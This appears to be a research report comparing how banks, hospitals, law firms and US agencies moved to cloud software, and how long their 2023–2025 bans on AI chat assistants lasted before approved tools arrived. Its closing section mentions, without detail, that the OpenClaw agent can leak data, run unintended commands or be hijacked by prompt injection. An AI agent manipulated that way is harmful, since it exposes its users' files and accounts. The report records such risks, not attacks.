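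Lawyers were less likely to take precautions that required some effort. In 2019, 94% said a supplier's reputation mattered to them, but only 23% had looked into the supplier's history, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers are failing at cybersecurity, says ABA TechReport 2019* (2019). About 4% had negotiated a confidentiality agreement. In the 2016 survey, 30% of users said they limited their cloud use to non-confidential work.

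### What the bar associations required

State bar associations published ethics opinions on whether lawyers could use the cloud. The State Bar of California's *Electronic Files* lists opinions from New York in 2010, Oregon in 2011, Massachusetts in 2012 and Connecticut in 2013, among others. According to LawNext's *Cloud Ethics Opinions Full List* (2014), 19 states had considered the question by May 2014.

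The ethics opinions all allowed lawyers to use cloud software. Those that Daniel Vincent, a law student, summarised in *Cloud Technology* set a standard of "reasonable care". They commonly required lawyers to consult a data security expert, unless they were experts themselves, and to review the security measures from time to time. Florida's proposed opinion of January 2013 asked lawyers to check that the supplier had adequate safeguards for client information (Ambrogi, 2013, *Florida Legal Ethics Opinion Clears Way for Cloud Computing*). Some committees gave detailed scenarios, while others stayed general. Kentucky's committee took no position on particular practices in 2014 because "technology evolves every day" (ABA Journal, *Lawyers have an ethical duty to safeguard confidential information in the cloud*).

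Lawyers' use of the cloud doubled between 2011 and 2013, while many of these ethics opinions were coming out, which fits the idea that permission mattered. But use then stalled for two years, when most of the opinions were in place, and the biggest jump came in 2017. Few lawyers seem to have read the opinions. In 2016, 24% of non-users said a lack of ethics guidance had kept them from using the cloud, although at least 20 state ethics panels had approved it. The opinions may still have helped indirectly, by giving suppliers something to show hesitant customers. A fair test would compare lawyers in New York with lawyers in states that ruled later, but national percentages don't allow that comparison.

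### Businesses in the European Union

Eurostat asks enterprises with at least ten staff whether they pay for cloud services. The share that do rose from 17.8% in 2014 to 52.7% in 2025, according to EUbusiness. Eurostat's *Cloud computing services used by more than one out of four enterprises* (2018) reported 26% for 2018, and Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus enterprises keep pace with EU shift to cloud services* (2026) reported 45.3% for 2023. Eurostat first published 19% for 2014. The 17.8% is probably lower because it excludes the United Kingdom, where use was well above average. The 26% includes the UK, so growth from 2018 to 2023 was slightly larger than these figures show.

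These surveys are very large, with 158,000 companies taking part in 2018, according to Computer Weekly's *UK named sixth-biggest consumer of cloud services in EU*. But the series leaves out the financial sector, according to the label on DBnomics' *Cloud computing services by size class of enterprise*, and Eurostat does not list hospitals or public administration among its sectors. The figures therefore describe ordinary businesses, most of which faced lighter rules than a bank.

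The share varies widely between countries, and so does its growth. In 2025 it was 79.2% in Finland, 75.6% in Italy and 17.8% in Bulgaria, the EU-wide level 11 years earlier. Italy's share more than tripled in seven years, from 23% in 2018, when it was below the EU average. Greece's rose only from 13% to 24.3% over the same period. Cyprus's fell from 52.9% in 2023 to 51.4% in 2025.

Eurostat also asks cloud users which services they buy. Multiplying the share of cloud users that buy each service by the share of enterprises that use any cloud service gives a rough measure of how deeply enterprises overall have adopted the cloud.

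| Paid cloud service (% of all EU enterprises) | 2014 | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 19 | 26 | 53 |
| E-mail | 13 | 18 | 45 |
| File storage | 10 | 18 | 38 |
| Office software | 6 | 14 | 38 |
| Finance or accounting software | 6 | 10 | 31 |
| Hosting the firm's database | 7 | 12 | 24 |
| Managing customer information | 4 | 8 | 15 |

Businesses moved their e-mail to the cloud first and their accounts later. By 2025 most used some cloud service, but fewer than a third kept their accounts on one. Part of the gap exists because not every firm needs every service. A small firm, for example, may have no customer database to move. Caution also contributed. In 2014, cloud users told Eurostat that the risk of a security breach was the main limit on wider use.

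Among firms that did not use the cloud in 2014, 42% cited insufficient knowledge and 37% the risk of a security breach, according to Eurostat's *Cloud computing services used by one out of every five enterprises* (2014). Security was the top concern among non-users in two sectors, information and communication, and professional, scientific and technical services. Even so, those sectors had the highest cloud use, at 45% and 27% of firms, compared with 14% to 20% in other sectors, probably because they also had the most to gain.

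### Whether lawyers were slower

Lawyers look like fast adopters next to EU enterprises, although the ABA's summaries described them as lagging behind business. In 2018, 55% of lawyers used cloud software, compared with Eurostat's figure of 26% for EU enterprises. Kennedy contrasted the 55% with a figure of 96% for businesses in general, from a report by RightScale, a company that sold cloud management software. Lawyers' share rose from about 20% to just over 50% in the five years to 2017, while EU enterprises took 11 years to make the same rise.

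Neither comparison is sound, because the surveys measure different things in different places. The ABA survey counted lawyers with free Dropbox accounts as cloud users, but Eurostat counts only paid services. In Latvia, for example, 51.9% of enterprises used some cloud service in 2025 and 44.1% paid for one, according to the Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia's *The use of paid cloud computing services is increasing in Latvian enterprises*. The ABA's "ever used" wording also raises the lawyers' figure.

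Other differences lower the lawyers' figure relative to the enterprises'. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reported that 85% of large EU businesses used the cloud in 2025, compared with 52% of smaller ones. One reason for the gap is that a single department's purchase can make a whole enterprise a user. Eurostat leaves out the smallest businesses, while 59% of the ABA's respondents in 2020 worked alone or in firms of two to nine lawyers. Lawyers who used the cloud without recognising it also counted as non-users.

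The closest match in the European data is the professional, scientific and technical sector, which includes law firms. Cloud use in that sector rose from 27% in 2014 to about 43% in 2018, while use among American lawyers rose from 33% to 55%. Subtracting 8 points for free services, as the Latvian gap suggests, lowers the lawyers' 2018 figure to about 47%. This adjustment is crude, and the comparison is still between Americans and Europeans, but it shows no sign that the duty of confidentiality made lawyers slower than other professionals to adopt cloud software.

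## Banks, hospitals and governments: cloud services under rules

Eurostat's business figures leave out banks, hospitals and government departments, which must by law protect customers' money, patients' records and official secrets. These institutions adopted cloud services too, but many of their managers first wanted to know whether a regulator would object. We can therefore date both the permission and the use.

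Amazon began renting out storage and computing power in 2006, which is a reasonable starting date for banks, hospitals and governments. Most of the concern was about the public cloud, in which many customers share one supplier's machines over the internet. A private cloud serves a single organisation and costs more. Customers can rent finished programs (software as a service, or SaaS) or computing power on which to run their own programs (infrastructure as a service). Switching to online email is fairly simple, but a bank may have to rewrite its own payment system to move it to the cloud.

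### Banks

Some banks used the cloud before their supervisors had published anything about it. By about 2010 the Spanish bank Bankinter was renting Amazon's computers to simulate losses on its loans. This kind of work suits the cloud because it needs a lot of computing power for a few hours, and a failure delays a report rather than a customer's payment.

The FFIEC (2012), a council through which US bank supervisors agree on common standards, released a statement on cloud computing on 10 July 2012. Its member agencies considered the cloud "another form of outsourcing", with the same basic risks and requirements as older forms, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *FFIEC issues statement on cloud computing*. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) consulted in November 2015 and published *Guidance for firms outsourcing to the 'cloud'* (2016) the following July. The FCA saw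 no fundamental reason why firms could not use cloud services, including public ones, within its rules, according to the law firm CMS's *FCA finalises guidance for firms outsourcing to the cloud*. The European Banking Authority, which writes common guidance for EU supervisors, issued cloud recommendations in 2017 and later merged them into broader outsourcing guidelines that applied from September 2019.

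None of these documents lifted a ban. The FCA's *Regulator Assessment* (2016) described its guidance as an explanation of outsourcing rules that firms should already have been following. Those rules were difficult to apply to a new kind of supplier. Firms that commented on the FCA's draft asked about access to data centres, subcontractors, the countries where suppliers would keep data, and plans for leaving a supplier. A bank can easily inspect a contractor that works for it alone, but a cloud company would create a security problem if it let in auditors from thousands of customers.

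Regulators kept adding requirements after giving permission. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, set out a fuller framework in 2021. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which makes many of the requirements binding law and puts critical suppliers under direct oversight, took effect in January 2025. New rules will also require UK firms to notify the FCA of important arrangements with outside suppliers from March 2027.

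Nearly all banks surveyed use the cloud, but a much smaller share of their work runs there. The US figures below come from the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *The Financial Services Sector's Adoption of Cloud Services* (2023), which drew on surveys by the American Bankers Association and the consultancy Accenture. The UK figure is from EY's *UK banks have less than 10% of business infrastructure currently migrated onto public cloud* (2020), and the euro-area figures are from *Outsourcing register* (2024), the European Central Bank's analysis of contracts that banks must report to it.

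| Banks surveyed | Any cloud use | How far it went |
|---|---|---|
| 11 UK banks, 2020 | – | 80% had moved less than a tenth of their systems to the public cloud |
| US banks, 2021 | over 90% | 5% called their use mature |
| Banks in several regions, 2021 | – | 8% of workloads were in the cloud on average; 24% of North American banks had partly moved core services |
| 109 large euro-area banks, end of 2022 | 99% | 94% used it for a critical function |

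The ECB's 94% includes any bank that relies on a cloud service for at least one critical function, meaning one whose failure would seriously harm the bank. Accenture's 24% is about moving core services, a much larger step. Only about 15% of euro-area banks' outsourcing contracts involved the cloud, although half of those cloud contracts supported critical functions. Spending kept rising after that. In the analysis based on end-2023 data, the average large euro-area bank spent about €57 million on cloud outsourcing, 13.5% more than a year earlier, according to the ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025).

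Banks also adopted some kinds of cloud service faster than others. The US Treasury reported that in a 2021 American Bankers Association survey, about 91% of banks used SaaS but only 29% rented infrastructure. The banks expected the infrastructure share to reach 52% within two years. Many SaaS users had switched to the online version of a program they already used, some because their suppliers had stopped offering any other version.

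The Bank of England's *How reliant are banks and insurers on cloud outsourcing?* (2020), a survey of the 30 largest banks and 27 largest insurers it supervised, shows the same preference for rented software. The banks had adopted nearly 2,000 cloud applications, about 65 each, and the insurers fewer than 100, or under four each, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud use charted in UK financial services survey*. The Bank of England warned that the gap was probably exaggerated, because banks had already answered two earlier rounds and had become better at reporting. File sharing and collaboration made up 23% of banks' uses.

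Consultancy surveys are harder to compare over time. Capgemini found that 91% of banks and insurers had started their "cloud journey", compared with 37% in 2020, according to Digitalisation World's *91% of banks and insurers have initiated their cloud journey*. The 37% is hard to reconcile with the 90% of US banks that used some cloud service in 2021, unless Capgemini's respondents took "journey" to mean a company-wide plan. More than half the firms in Capgemini's later survey had moved only a minimal part of their core applications.

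Banks also probably moved more slowly than they expected. In EY's survey, 27% of the banks (presumably three of the 11) expected to have at least half their systems in the public cloud by 2022. In a May 2022 survey by a cloud supplier, over two-thirds of banks wanted at least 30% of their applications and data in the cloud within three years, about triple the level at the time. Nobody seems to have checked either forecast. But fewer than a third of the people who told the Federal Reserve they would start mobile banking within a year did so, and a forecaster should discount banks' plans too.

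Pinsent Masons' *Cloud for financial services* (2025) reports that firms are no longer debating whether to use the cloud. Perceived security risks were a primary barrier to adoption in 2016, but 72% of the senior leaders the law firm surveyed for the report rated better security as an important or very important benefit of the cloud. One interviewee at a bank still expected the bank to need about ten more years to modernise its systems.

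The survey of just over 30 firms also asked which systems they were most hesitant to move. Payment processing and regulatory reporting each got 33%, core banking systems 28% and other systems 6%. These add up to 100%, so each firm apparently picked one answer. Almost every firm was most hesitant about work where an error would reach customers or regulators, but the share that refuses to move payments could be much higher or lower than 33%.

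Exchanges and clearing houses, which settle trades between banks, were more cautious than banks about moving to the cloud. The US Treasury found that most used the cloud for internal tasks such as human resources and kept many core processes, including clearing and settlement, on their own machines. One large institution planned to move its critical services within two years.

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) has the most recent figures on which financial firms still use their own servers. In its summary, 39% of traditional financial institutions use their own or local servers, compared with 23% of fintechs (younger, technology-based finance firms). The chapter with the underlying counts has 35% (50 of 143) and 16% (31 of 197), which are probably safer to use. These firms have not necessarily avoided the cloud, because respondents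 could name several kinds of infrastructure. A bank with its own servers and an Amazon account counts as a user of both. The question also seems to have been about what firms used for AI. Only 17% of traditional institutions used no cloud provider at all.

Financial regulators were further behind than the industry, with 46% using no cloud provider compared with 14%. The 46% figure combines regulators in richer and poorer countries, and the 123 who answered may not be typical. Still, the supervisors who judge banks' use of the cloud often have no experience of using it.

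### The US government

The US government both allowed its agencies to use cloud services and required them to move some of their work there. Recovery.gov, the website that tracked spending under the 2009 economic stimulus, moved to Amazon's public cloud in 2010. That December, the White House announced a "Cloud First" policy, under which each agency had to pick three services, move one within 12 months and move the other two within 18. The strategy that followed in February 2011 estimated that $20 billion of the government's $80 billion in yearly IT spending could move to the cloud. People sometimes misquote that figure as a savings target.

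Actual spending was far lower. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed seven large agencies. Their cloud spending had risen from $307 million in 2012 to $529 million, or from about 1% to 2% of their IT budgets. They used 101 cloud services, up from 21, and reported saving $96 million in total. Each agency had complied with the policy by moving some services, but nearly all their IT spending still went elsewhere. The government replaced "Cloud First" with a "Cloud Smart" strategy in 2019, and Pinsent Masons described a similar change in banks, from "cloud first" to "cloud appropriate".

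In December 2011 the government also set up the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), a common security review for cloud services. Without it, a supplier selling to 20 agencies might face 20 separate reviews. Under FedRAMP, the supplier goes through one full assessment against standard requirements, and other agencies can reuse the results when deciding whether to authorise the service. The supplier must then keep monitoring its security and report incidents.

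GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) reports that the number of authorisations at the 24 largest agencies rose from 390 in June 2017 to 926 in July 2019. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) reports a further rise of about 60% by April 2023, which implies a total of roughly 1,480. Growth therefore slowed from about 50% a year to about 13%. The totals count a service once for each agency that authorises it, so the number of separate services is smaller.

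In 2019, 15 of the 24 agencies said they did not always use FedRAMP, and one was using 90 cloud services that it had not authorised through the scheme. Some agencies said they couldn't find an approved service that met their needs, while others complained about the time, labour and cost, according to Route Fifty's *FedRAMP use grows, but not enough, GAO says* (2019). Counts of approved services therefore understate how much agencies used the cloud, and an official approval scheme doesn't necessarily keep out unapproved tools.

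GAO found that the actual costs of FedRAMP approval were unclear. Estimates from suppliers and agencies ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, according to FedScoop's *Agency FedRAMP usage increased but challenges persist, watchdog finds*.

The time approval took is better recorded. The programme said in 2019 that a streamlined process had cut the average from 24 months to 12. Approval took more than a year on average in 2024, so it was no faster than five years earlier. By August 2025 the average was about five weeks, after the General Services Administration, which runs the programme, had cut documentation and automated some of the checks (GSA, 2025). The five weeks probably covers only the government's review, not the months a supplier spends preparing for it.

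It is unknown how much sensitive civilian government work has moved to the cloud. FedRAMP grades services by how much harm a breach would cause, and it published requirements for the highest grade in 2016, ten years after Amazon launched its cloud service. But the total number of authorisations counts a simple survey tool the same as a system holding tax records. A useful measure would be the share of each agency's most sensitive systems running in the cloud each year, but nobody seems to publish it.

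### Intelligence and defence

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) signed a ten-year cloud contract with Amazon in 2013, reportedly worth $600 million. IBM, a losing bidder, challenged the award, but a federal court ruled for Amazon that October. The service, which held classified data, opened in 2014, when most banks were still experimenting with less sensitive work.

The CIA could do this because Amazon built the system for the intelligence agencies alone. The computers stood on government premises, staff with security clearances ran them, and they had no connection to the public internet. The agencies didn't have to share machines with outside customers or send secrets to a commercial data centre, the two things that worried most holdouts. They still got cloud software and could add computing power as needed. But they lost some of the public cloud's savings, because Amazon could not spread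 the cost of the machines over its other customers.

The CIA adopted the cloud's software early, but without the risk that made others hesitate. Few hospitals or law firms could have afforded the same arrangement. Large banks followed a milder version of it, and most institutions that the US Treasury interviewed had moved work to a private cloud before considering the public one. A forecaster who finds a very cautious institution using a new technology should check whether it is using the same product as everyone else.

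The Department of Defense was slower, partly because of how it bought cloud services. In 2015 it published security requirements that sorted these services into levels by the data they could handle, from public information to data classified as secret. It planned one contract for the whole department, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), worth up to $10 billion over ten years. It sought bids in 2018 and chose Microsoft in October 2019. Amazon sued, alleging political interference, and a judge halted the work in February 2020. The department cancelled JEDI in July 2021, saying its needs had changed.

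In December 2022 the Defense Department awarded JEDI's successor, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, with a ceiling of $9 billion. The new contract covers data at every level of classification. More than four years had passed since the department sought bids for JEDI, and little of that delay came from doubts about the cloud's security. Individual military services bought cloud computing through other contracts in the meantime, but there is no public figure for how much of the department's sensitive work had moved to the cloud.

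### Hospitals

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires US hospitals to protect patients' records. A company that handles these records for a hospital is a "business associate" and must sign a contract accepting legal duties to protect them. For years it was unclear whether this applied to companies that only stored the data. A 2013 rule change extended the definition to companies that "maintain" records, and Amazon and Google began signing such contracts that year.

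In October 2016, the US health department published HIPAA guidance confirming that hospitals could keep patient records in the cloud if the supplier signed the required contract. A supplier counted as a business associate even if it held only encrypted records and had no key to decrypt them. Hospitals also had to assess the risks themselves, because the department did not certify or recommend any service.

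Some hospital staff were using cloud services before the guidance came out. In July 2016, Oregon Health & Science University agreed to pay $2.7 million to settle an investigation by the health department. The department had found, among other failings, that trainee doctors stored information on more than 3,000 patients in an online service with which the university had no such contract. This was shadow use, like the Dropbox accounts at large law firms.

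Hospitals' official use of the cloud was already widespread before government guidance confirmed that it was allowed. In a 2014 survey of health IT managers by HIMSS Analytics, the research arm of a health technology association, 83% said their organisations used cloud services. The group's 2017 survey found about 65%. Hospitals almost certainly didn't abandon the cloud after the guidance, so the drop probably arose because the surveys were small and reached different people. Neither is precise enough to show whether the guidance had any effect. They suggest only that most hospitals were using some cloud service at least two years before it appeared.

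The share of hospitals that kept their main patient records in a public cloud is not known for either date. Many hospitals have long paid the maker of their records software to run it in the maker's own data centre, and a survey respondent could reasonably call that "cloud" or not. In England, the National Health Service told its organisations in January 2018 guidance that they could put patient data in the public cloud with suitable safeguards.

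### Years from first availability

The table counts years from 2006. "At most" means a survey found majority use by the year shown, so use may have passed half earlier. The permission date is that of the first broad guidance or approval scheme, except for the intelligence agencies, for which it is the date of the CIA's contract.

| Institutions | Permission | Most used it for something | Most used it for sensitive work |
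|---|---|---|---|
| US banks | 6 years (2012) | At most 15 (2021) | More than 15; 24% of North American banks had partly moved core services in 2021 |
| UK banks | 10 years (2016) | Probably at most 13 (2019) | Unknown |
| Large euro-area banks | 11 years (2017) | At most 16 (2022) | At most 16 (2022), counting any critical function |
| US civilian agencies | 5 years (2011) | At most 13 (2019) | Unknown |
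| US intelligence agencies, in a cloud built for them | 7 years (2013) | Unknown | Unknown; first use after 8 years (2014) |
| US defence department | 9 years (2015) | Unknown | Unknown; contract for all levels of secrecy after 16 years (2022) |
| US hospitals | 10 years (2016) | At most 8 (2014) | Unknown |

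## Bans on AI chat assistants since 2023 and how long they lasted

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By the end of February 2023, New York City's public schools and several of the world's largest banks had barred it. Other companies, government agencies and part of the US military soon did the same, and most have since given their staff some kind of AI assistant. These bans are the closest precedent for AI agents, because the same kinds of institutions restricted similar software, mostly for fear of losing control of their data.

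In the table, a ban is a rule or network block that bars ordinary users from public AI chat tools, even if managers can grant exceptions. It ends when the institution gives a large group of those users a general-purpose AI assistant in any form, so a ban can end while public ChatGPT stays blocked. The last column shows the time from the calendar month of the ban to the calendar month of the first approved use.

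| Institution | Ban and stated reason | First approved use | What people got | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City schools | January 2023; safety and accuracy | May 2023 | The same public product | 4 |
| Samsung (phones and appliances) | May 2023; leaked company data | November 2023 | Its own model, Gauss | 6 |
| US Space Force | September 2023; data security | June 2024 | The Air Force's own experimental chatbot | 9 |
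| JPMorgan | February 2023; controls on outside software | July 2024 | A private version of ChatGPT | 17 |
| US House (Copilot only) | March 2024; leaks to unapproved cloud services | September 2025 | A business version with extra protections | 18 |
| General Services Administration | June 2023; leaks of federal data | March 2025 | An in-house chatbot running outside models | 21 |
| Citigroup | February 2023; controls on outside software | December 2024 | In-house tools | 22 |
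| Goldman Sachs | February 2023; controls on outside software | January 2025 or earlier | An in-house assistant running outside models | At most 23 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | May 2023; legal, security and privacy concerns | May 2025 | An OpenAI model inside an in-house program | 24 |
| Veterans Affairs | July 2023; sensitive data | July 2025 or earlier | Microsoft's Copilot Chat | At most 24 |
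| Social Security Administration | 2023, month unknown; reason unknown | April 2025 | A secured staff chatbot | 16 to 27 |
| Agriculture Department | October 2023; "high" risk | None by 2025, apart from tests | – | At least 15 |

### Banks and Samsung

JPMorgan's restriction on ChatGPT became public in the week of 20 February 2023. Estrada (2023) reported in *A major bank has banned ChatGPT* that it was part of the bank's standard controls on outside software, not a response to any incident. Within about a week, Retail Banker International reported that Bank of America, Citigroup, Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs had also barred ChatGPT, while Wells Fargo had limited its use. Banks had reason to be strict, because in 2021 and 2022 US regulators fined a dozen of them more than $2 billion in total after employees used private messaging services without permission. Bank of America put ChatGPT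 on the same list of unapproved apps as WhatsApp.

JPMorgan ended its ban by building its own version of ChatGPT, called LLM Suite. In July 2024 it gave the tool to "many" employees in asset and wealth management, according to a memo described in *JPMorgan launches ‘research analyst’ chatbot to help staff with writing* (Wee and Chanjaroen, 2024). Within weeks more than 60,000 employees had it, according to NBC DFW's *JPMorgan Chase is giving its employees an AI assistant*. Teresa Heitsenrether, the bank's chief data officer, said the bank had not wanted an outside company to train models on its data. LLM Suite is a wrapper, a program the bank controls that passes employees' requests to an outside model.

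Citigroup gave about 140,000 employees in eight countries its own AI tools in December 2024, including one that searches the bank's internal policies, according to Bautzer's *Citigroup rolls out artificial intelligence tools for employees in eight countries*. Goldman Sachs started with its software developers in 2024 and extended its assistant to 10,000 employees in January 2025. It launched the assistant firm-wide that June, according to Fox Business' *Goldman Sachs announces firmwide launch of AI assistant*. The assistant lets staff choose among models from several companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Deutsche Bank also built a staff assistant with Google's help, according to Google's *How betting on the cloud set the stage for gen AI*, but its launch date is unclear.

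Samsung had let employees use ChatGPT until some of them leaked sensitive data, according to SamMobile. The ban that followed applied to the division that makes phones and appliances, according to NDTV. On 1 May 2023 Samsung threatened to discipline or dismiss staff who broke its rules, Fortune (2023) reported, though it later called the ban temporary. That November it unveiled Gauss, its own model, which employees were already using.

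The division did not allow ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude until 12 June 2026, according to Inven Global's *Samsung Electronics Officially Approves Use of External Generative AI Tools*. The division's ban lasted six months if an in-house model counts as the end, and 37 months if only outside assistants do. Some other Samsung companies, such as the battery maker Samsung SDI, had relaxed their rules earlier.

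### Schools, Congress and federal agencies

New York City's schools had the shortest ban in the table and were the only institution to go straight back to the same public product. They had worried about safety and accuracy, and lifted the ban on 18 May 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Public Schools Allow ChatGPT Use After ‘Knee-Jerk’ Ban* (2023). A private version would have done little about those worries, but it did much to settle the banks' concern about confidentiality. The ban was also looser than the news coverage suggested, as the schools chancellor wrote in Chalkbeat that schools could request access to ChatGPT, as they could to YouTube or Netflix.

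The US House of Representatives restricted ChatGPT in June 2023 but allowed limited use of the paid version. In March 2024 it banned Microsoft's Copilot over the risk that it would leak House data to unapproved cloud services, according to Axios' *Congress bans staff use of Microsoft's AI Copilot* (2024). Technical staff began testing Copilot again in June 2025. That September the House offered some staff in each office a version with "heightened legal and data protections", according to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025). FedScoop reported that this was a one-year pilot.

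In a memo dated 29 September 2023, the Space Force paused the use of web-based AI tools with government data (Stars and Stripes, 2023). In June 2024 its members could use NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot that the Air Force ran on a military network. All US defence staff gained access to a broader service, GenAI.mil, in December 2025 (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*).

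Civilian agencies mostly feared leaks as well. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, warned in its order that an AI model could learn from data staff typed in and later reveal it to others. GSA's own chatbot, which it opened to all staff in March 2025, had no access to the agency's internal documents, according to FedScoop's *GSA debuts new generative AI tool for workers*. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told staff not to enter non-public information even into its approved tool, and to review everything the tool produced, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s EPA Develops New AI Tool to Aid Staff, Not Decide Policy* (2025).

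The Social Security Administration's chatbot was for writing, summarising, research and help with code, according to Government Executive's *SSA is rolling out a new chatbot for employees* (2025). Veterans Affairs went further. By July 2025 all its employees could use Copilot Chat, which the department had approved for patients' health data, according to VA training slides. MeriTalk describes VA GPT, another chat tool for all the department's staff. VA GPT's start date is unclear, so the department's ban may have ended earlier than the table shows.

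The Agriculture Department kept its ban when the others relented. It barred staff from using generative AI in their official work, though its guidance (USDA, 2023) let agencies develop and test it for approved scientific research. According to USDA slides from 2025, the department still blocked the major AI websites and had approved no chat tools beyond tests of Copilot. Copilot was very popular in those tests, and a decision on licences was due that October.

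The table leaves out two other kinds of ban because neither was a cautious institution's decision about its own staff. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT nationally in 2023 and lifted the block about a month later, after OpenAI added disclosures and privacy tools, according to PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's Italy ban reversed after privacy concerns addressed*. In 2026 the US State Department stopped using Claude because the president ordered it to, TechRadar reported.

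### The middle duration

The 11 completed bans lasted a median of 21 months, using the latest possible date wherever the table gives a range. This figure leaves out the Agriculture Department's ban, which had not ended after 15 months. Leaving out unfinished bans removes some of the longest ones and makes the median look too short, but treating 15 months as this ban's full length would also be wrong.

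Statisticians handle this problem with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which counts an unfinished case only for as long as someone observed it. Three of the 12 bans ended within nine months, leaving 75% in force. The Agriculture Department's ban drops out of the count at 15 months, leaving eight. Bans then ended at 17, 18 and 21 months, so the share still in force was 75% × 7/8 × 6/7 × 5/6, or about 47%. The median duration is the first month at which this share falls to half or below, again 21 months.

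The median length of the bans changes little when the uncertain cases are counted differently. Counting Samsung's ban as 37 months raises the median to 22 months. Bank of America, Deutsche Bank and the Energy Department also had bans, but it is unclear when they ended. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's cyber defence agency, was still blocking ChatGPT in January 2026, but it is unclear when it started. If these four bans and the Agriculture Department's had lasted longer than all the others, the median would be between 23 and 24 months. Using the earliest possible end dates for the bans at Goldman Sachs, Veterans Affairs and Social Security lowers the median to 16 months.

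The 11 completed bans are not a random sample, because journalists chose most of them by reporting on them. Even in a random sample, so few cases would leave the typical duration uncertain: the range from the third-shortest to the third-longest, here 9 to 24 months, would contain the true median about 93% of the time.

### Why famous cases mislead

Reporters cover a ban when the institution is well known, and they are more likely to return to the story if the institution lifts the ban. A regional hospital that blocked ChatGPT in 2023 and still does would probably never appear in the news. Famous institutions also have more money and technical staff. JPMorgan could build a private version of ChatGPT, while a small law firm has to wait for a supplier to sell one it trusts. Both effects make the bans on a list of famous cases shorter, on average, than bans in general. Bans that lasted only a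 few weeks may also go unreported, which has the opposite but probably smaller effect.

A better sample starts from a full list of institutions rather than from bans that made the news. FedScoop's *How risky is ChatGPT?*, from about early 2024, comes close for the US government, covering 23 large civilian agencies and describing the approach of 18. Six of the 18 had blocked ChatGPT or similar tools: Agriculture, Energy, Veterans Affairs, the EPA, the General Services Administration and Social Security. Most of the other 12 had set conditions on use or were still writing their rules, so a ban was not the usual response even among cautious institutions.

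The median duration for these agencies is about 24 months, compared with 17 for the seven other institutions in the table. Fame may account for some of the gap, but the agencies also belong to the same government. Four of them are known to have had approved tools by July 2025, and the White House had told agencies that April to speed up their use of AI, so the four are not really independent cases. However, the EPA had begun work on its tool under the previous administration, so the White House didn't start all of these projects.

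Many of these blocks were also partial. The Energy Department made exceptions for particular needs and already had a secure environment where employees could test AI tools, according to FedScoop's *More federal agencies join in temporarily blocking or banning ChatGPT*. The bans would look much shorter if exceptions and small trials counted as adoption.

### Use without permission

Official dates also miss shadow use. Surveys and network records from the 2010s found a lot of it. In a 2013 survey of 600 employees for the security company McAfee, more than 80% admitted using online software that their employer had not approved. In 2015 the network equipment maker Cisco found from network traffic that organisations used about 730 cloud services on average, while their IT chiefs had estimated about 51.

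Workers did the same with AI. Salesforce, a business software company, surveyed more than 14,000 workers in 14 countries in 2023, and 28% said they used generative AI at work. Of those users, 55% had used tools their employer had not approved, and 40% had used tools their employer had banned. About 11% of all the workers surveyed (0.28 × 0.40) had used a banned AI tool. In a 2024 survey of 31,000 office workers by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 75% used AI at work, and 78% of those users brought their own tools.

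The Salesforce figure for banned tools is the more useful of the two for judging bans, because "unapproved" and "brought their own" also cover people whose employers had no policy. All these companies sell products meant to replace or control unapproved tools, so they had an interest in finding a lot of unapproved use. But workers may hide such use from a survey.

Official figures understate AI use during a ban and exaggerate the jump when it ends. For example, a tenth of staff may already use a banned tool while the employer's official figure is zero. If the employer then approves a tool and 60% of staff take it up, the official figure rises by 60 percentage points, but the share using AI rises by only about 50. A forecast question about approved use should still go by official dates, but staff surveys are a better guide to demand.

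Exceptions for senior people can also hide demand for a blocked tool. CISA's acting director used ChatGPT for work in the summer of 2025 under a temporary exception to the agency's block, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief’s ChatGPT Use Reveals ‘Shadow AI’ Risks* (2026).

### Bans on agents in 2026

In early 2026, companies began banning OpenClaw, a free AI agent that people install on their own computers and can connect to their email, files and chat accounts. Security experts told Fortune (2026) that its lack of restrictions made it appealing but also gave it many ways to leak data, run unintended commands or be manipulated by prompt injection. CloudOne Digital's *Company-Wide Security Alert* gave similar reasons for a ban, noting that the software could read and write files, execute commands and install extensions.

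The South Korean technology companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun banned OpenClaw by early February, according to OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026), an AI-written summary of press reports. Massive, which provides internet proxy tools, warned its staff about OpenClaw on 26 January, before any of them had installed it, according to Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*. The Meta restriction in that headline was only one executive's order to his own team.

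AI browsers, web browsers with a built-in agent that can click and type on sites where the user is logged in, raised similar fears. In December 2025 the research firm Gartner advised companies to block them for the time being. An IT department can do that with a software setting and has little reason to announce it, so there is no good public list of institutions that have blocked them. Banks that block their customers' agents are a different case because they are restricting software used by outsiders, not by their own employees.

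Some companies quickly allowed limited use after a ban. The software company Valere banned OpenClaw in late January, and about a week later let its research team try it on an old computer to look for flaws and ways to fix them. This trial would not count as the end of a ban in the table.

Other companies accepted AI from a supplier they trusted while keeping OpenClaw out. Kakao has worked with OpenAI to put ChatGPT into its messaging app, KakaoTalk. Samsung's phone division had just allowed outside chatbots when, in June 2026, the company agreed to give ChatGPT and Codex to its Korean employees and to that division's staff worldwide, according to OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026). Codex, an agent that writes and runs software, comes with a supplier's contract and security controls that someone installing OpenClaw at home does not get.

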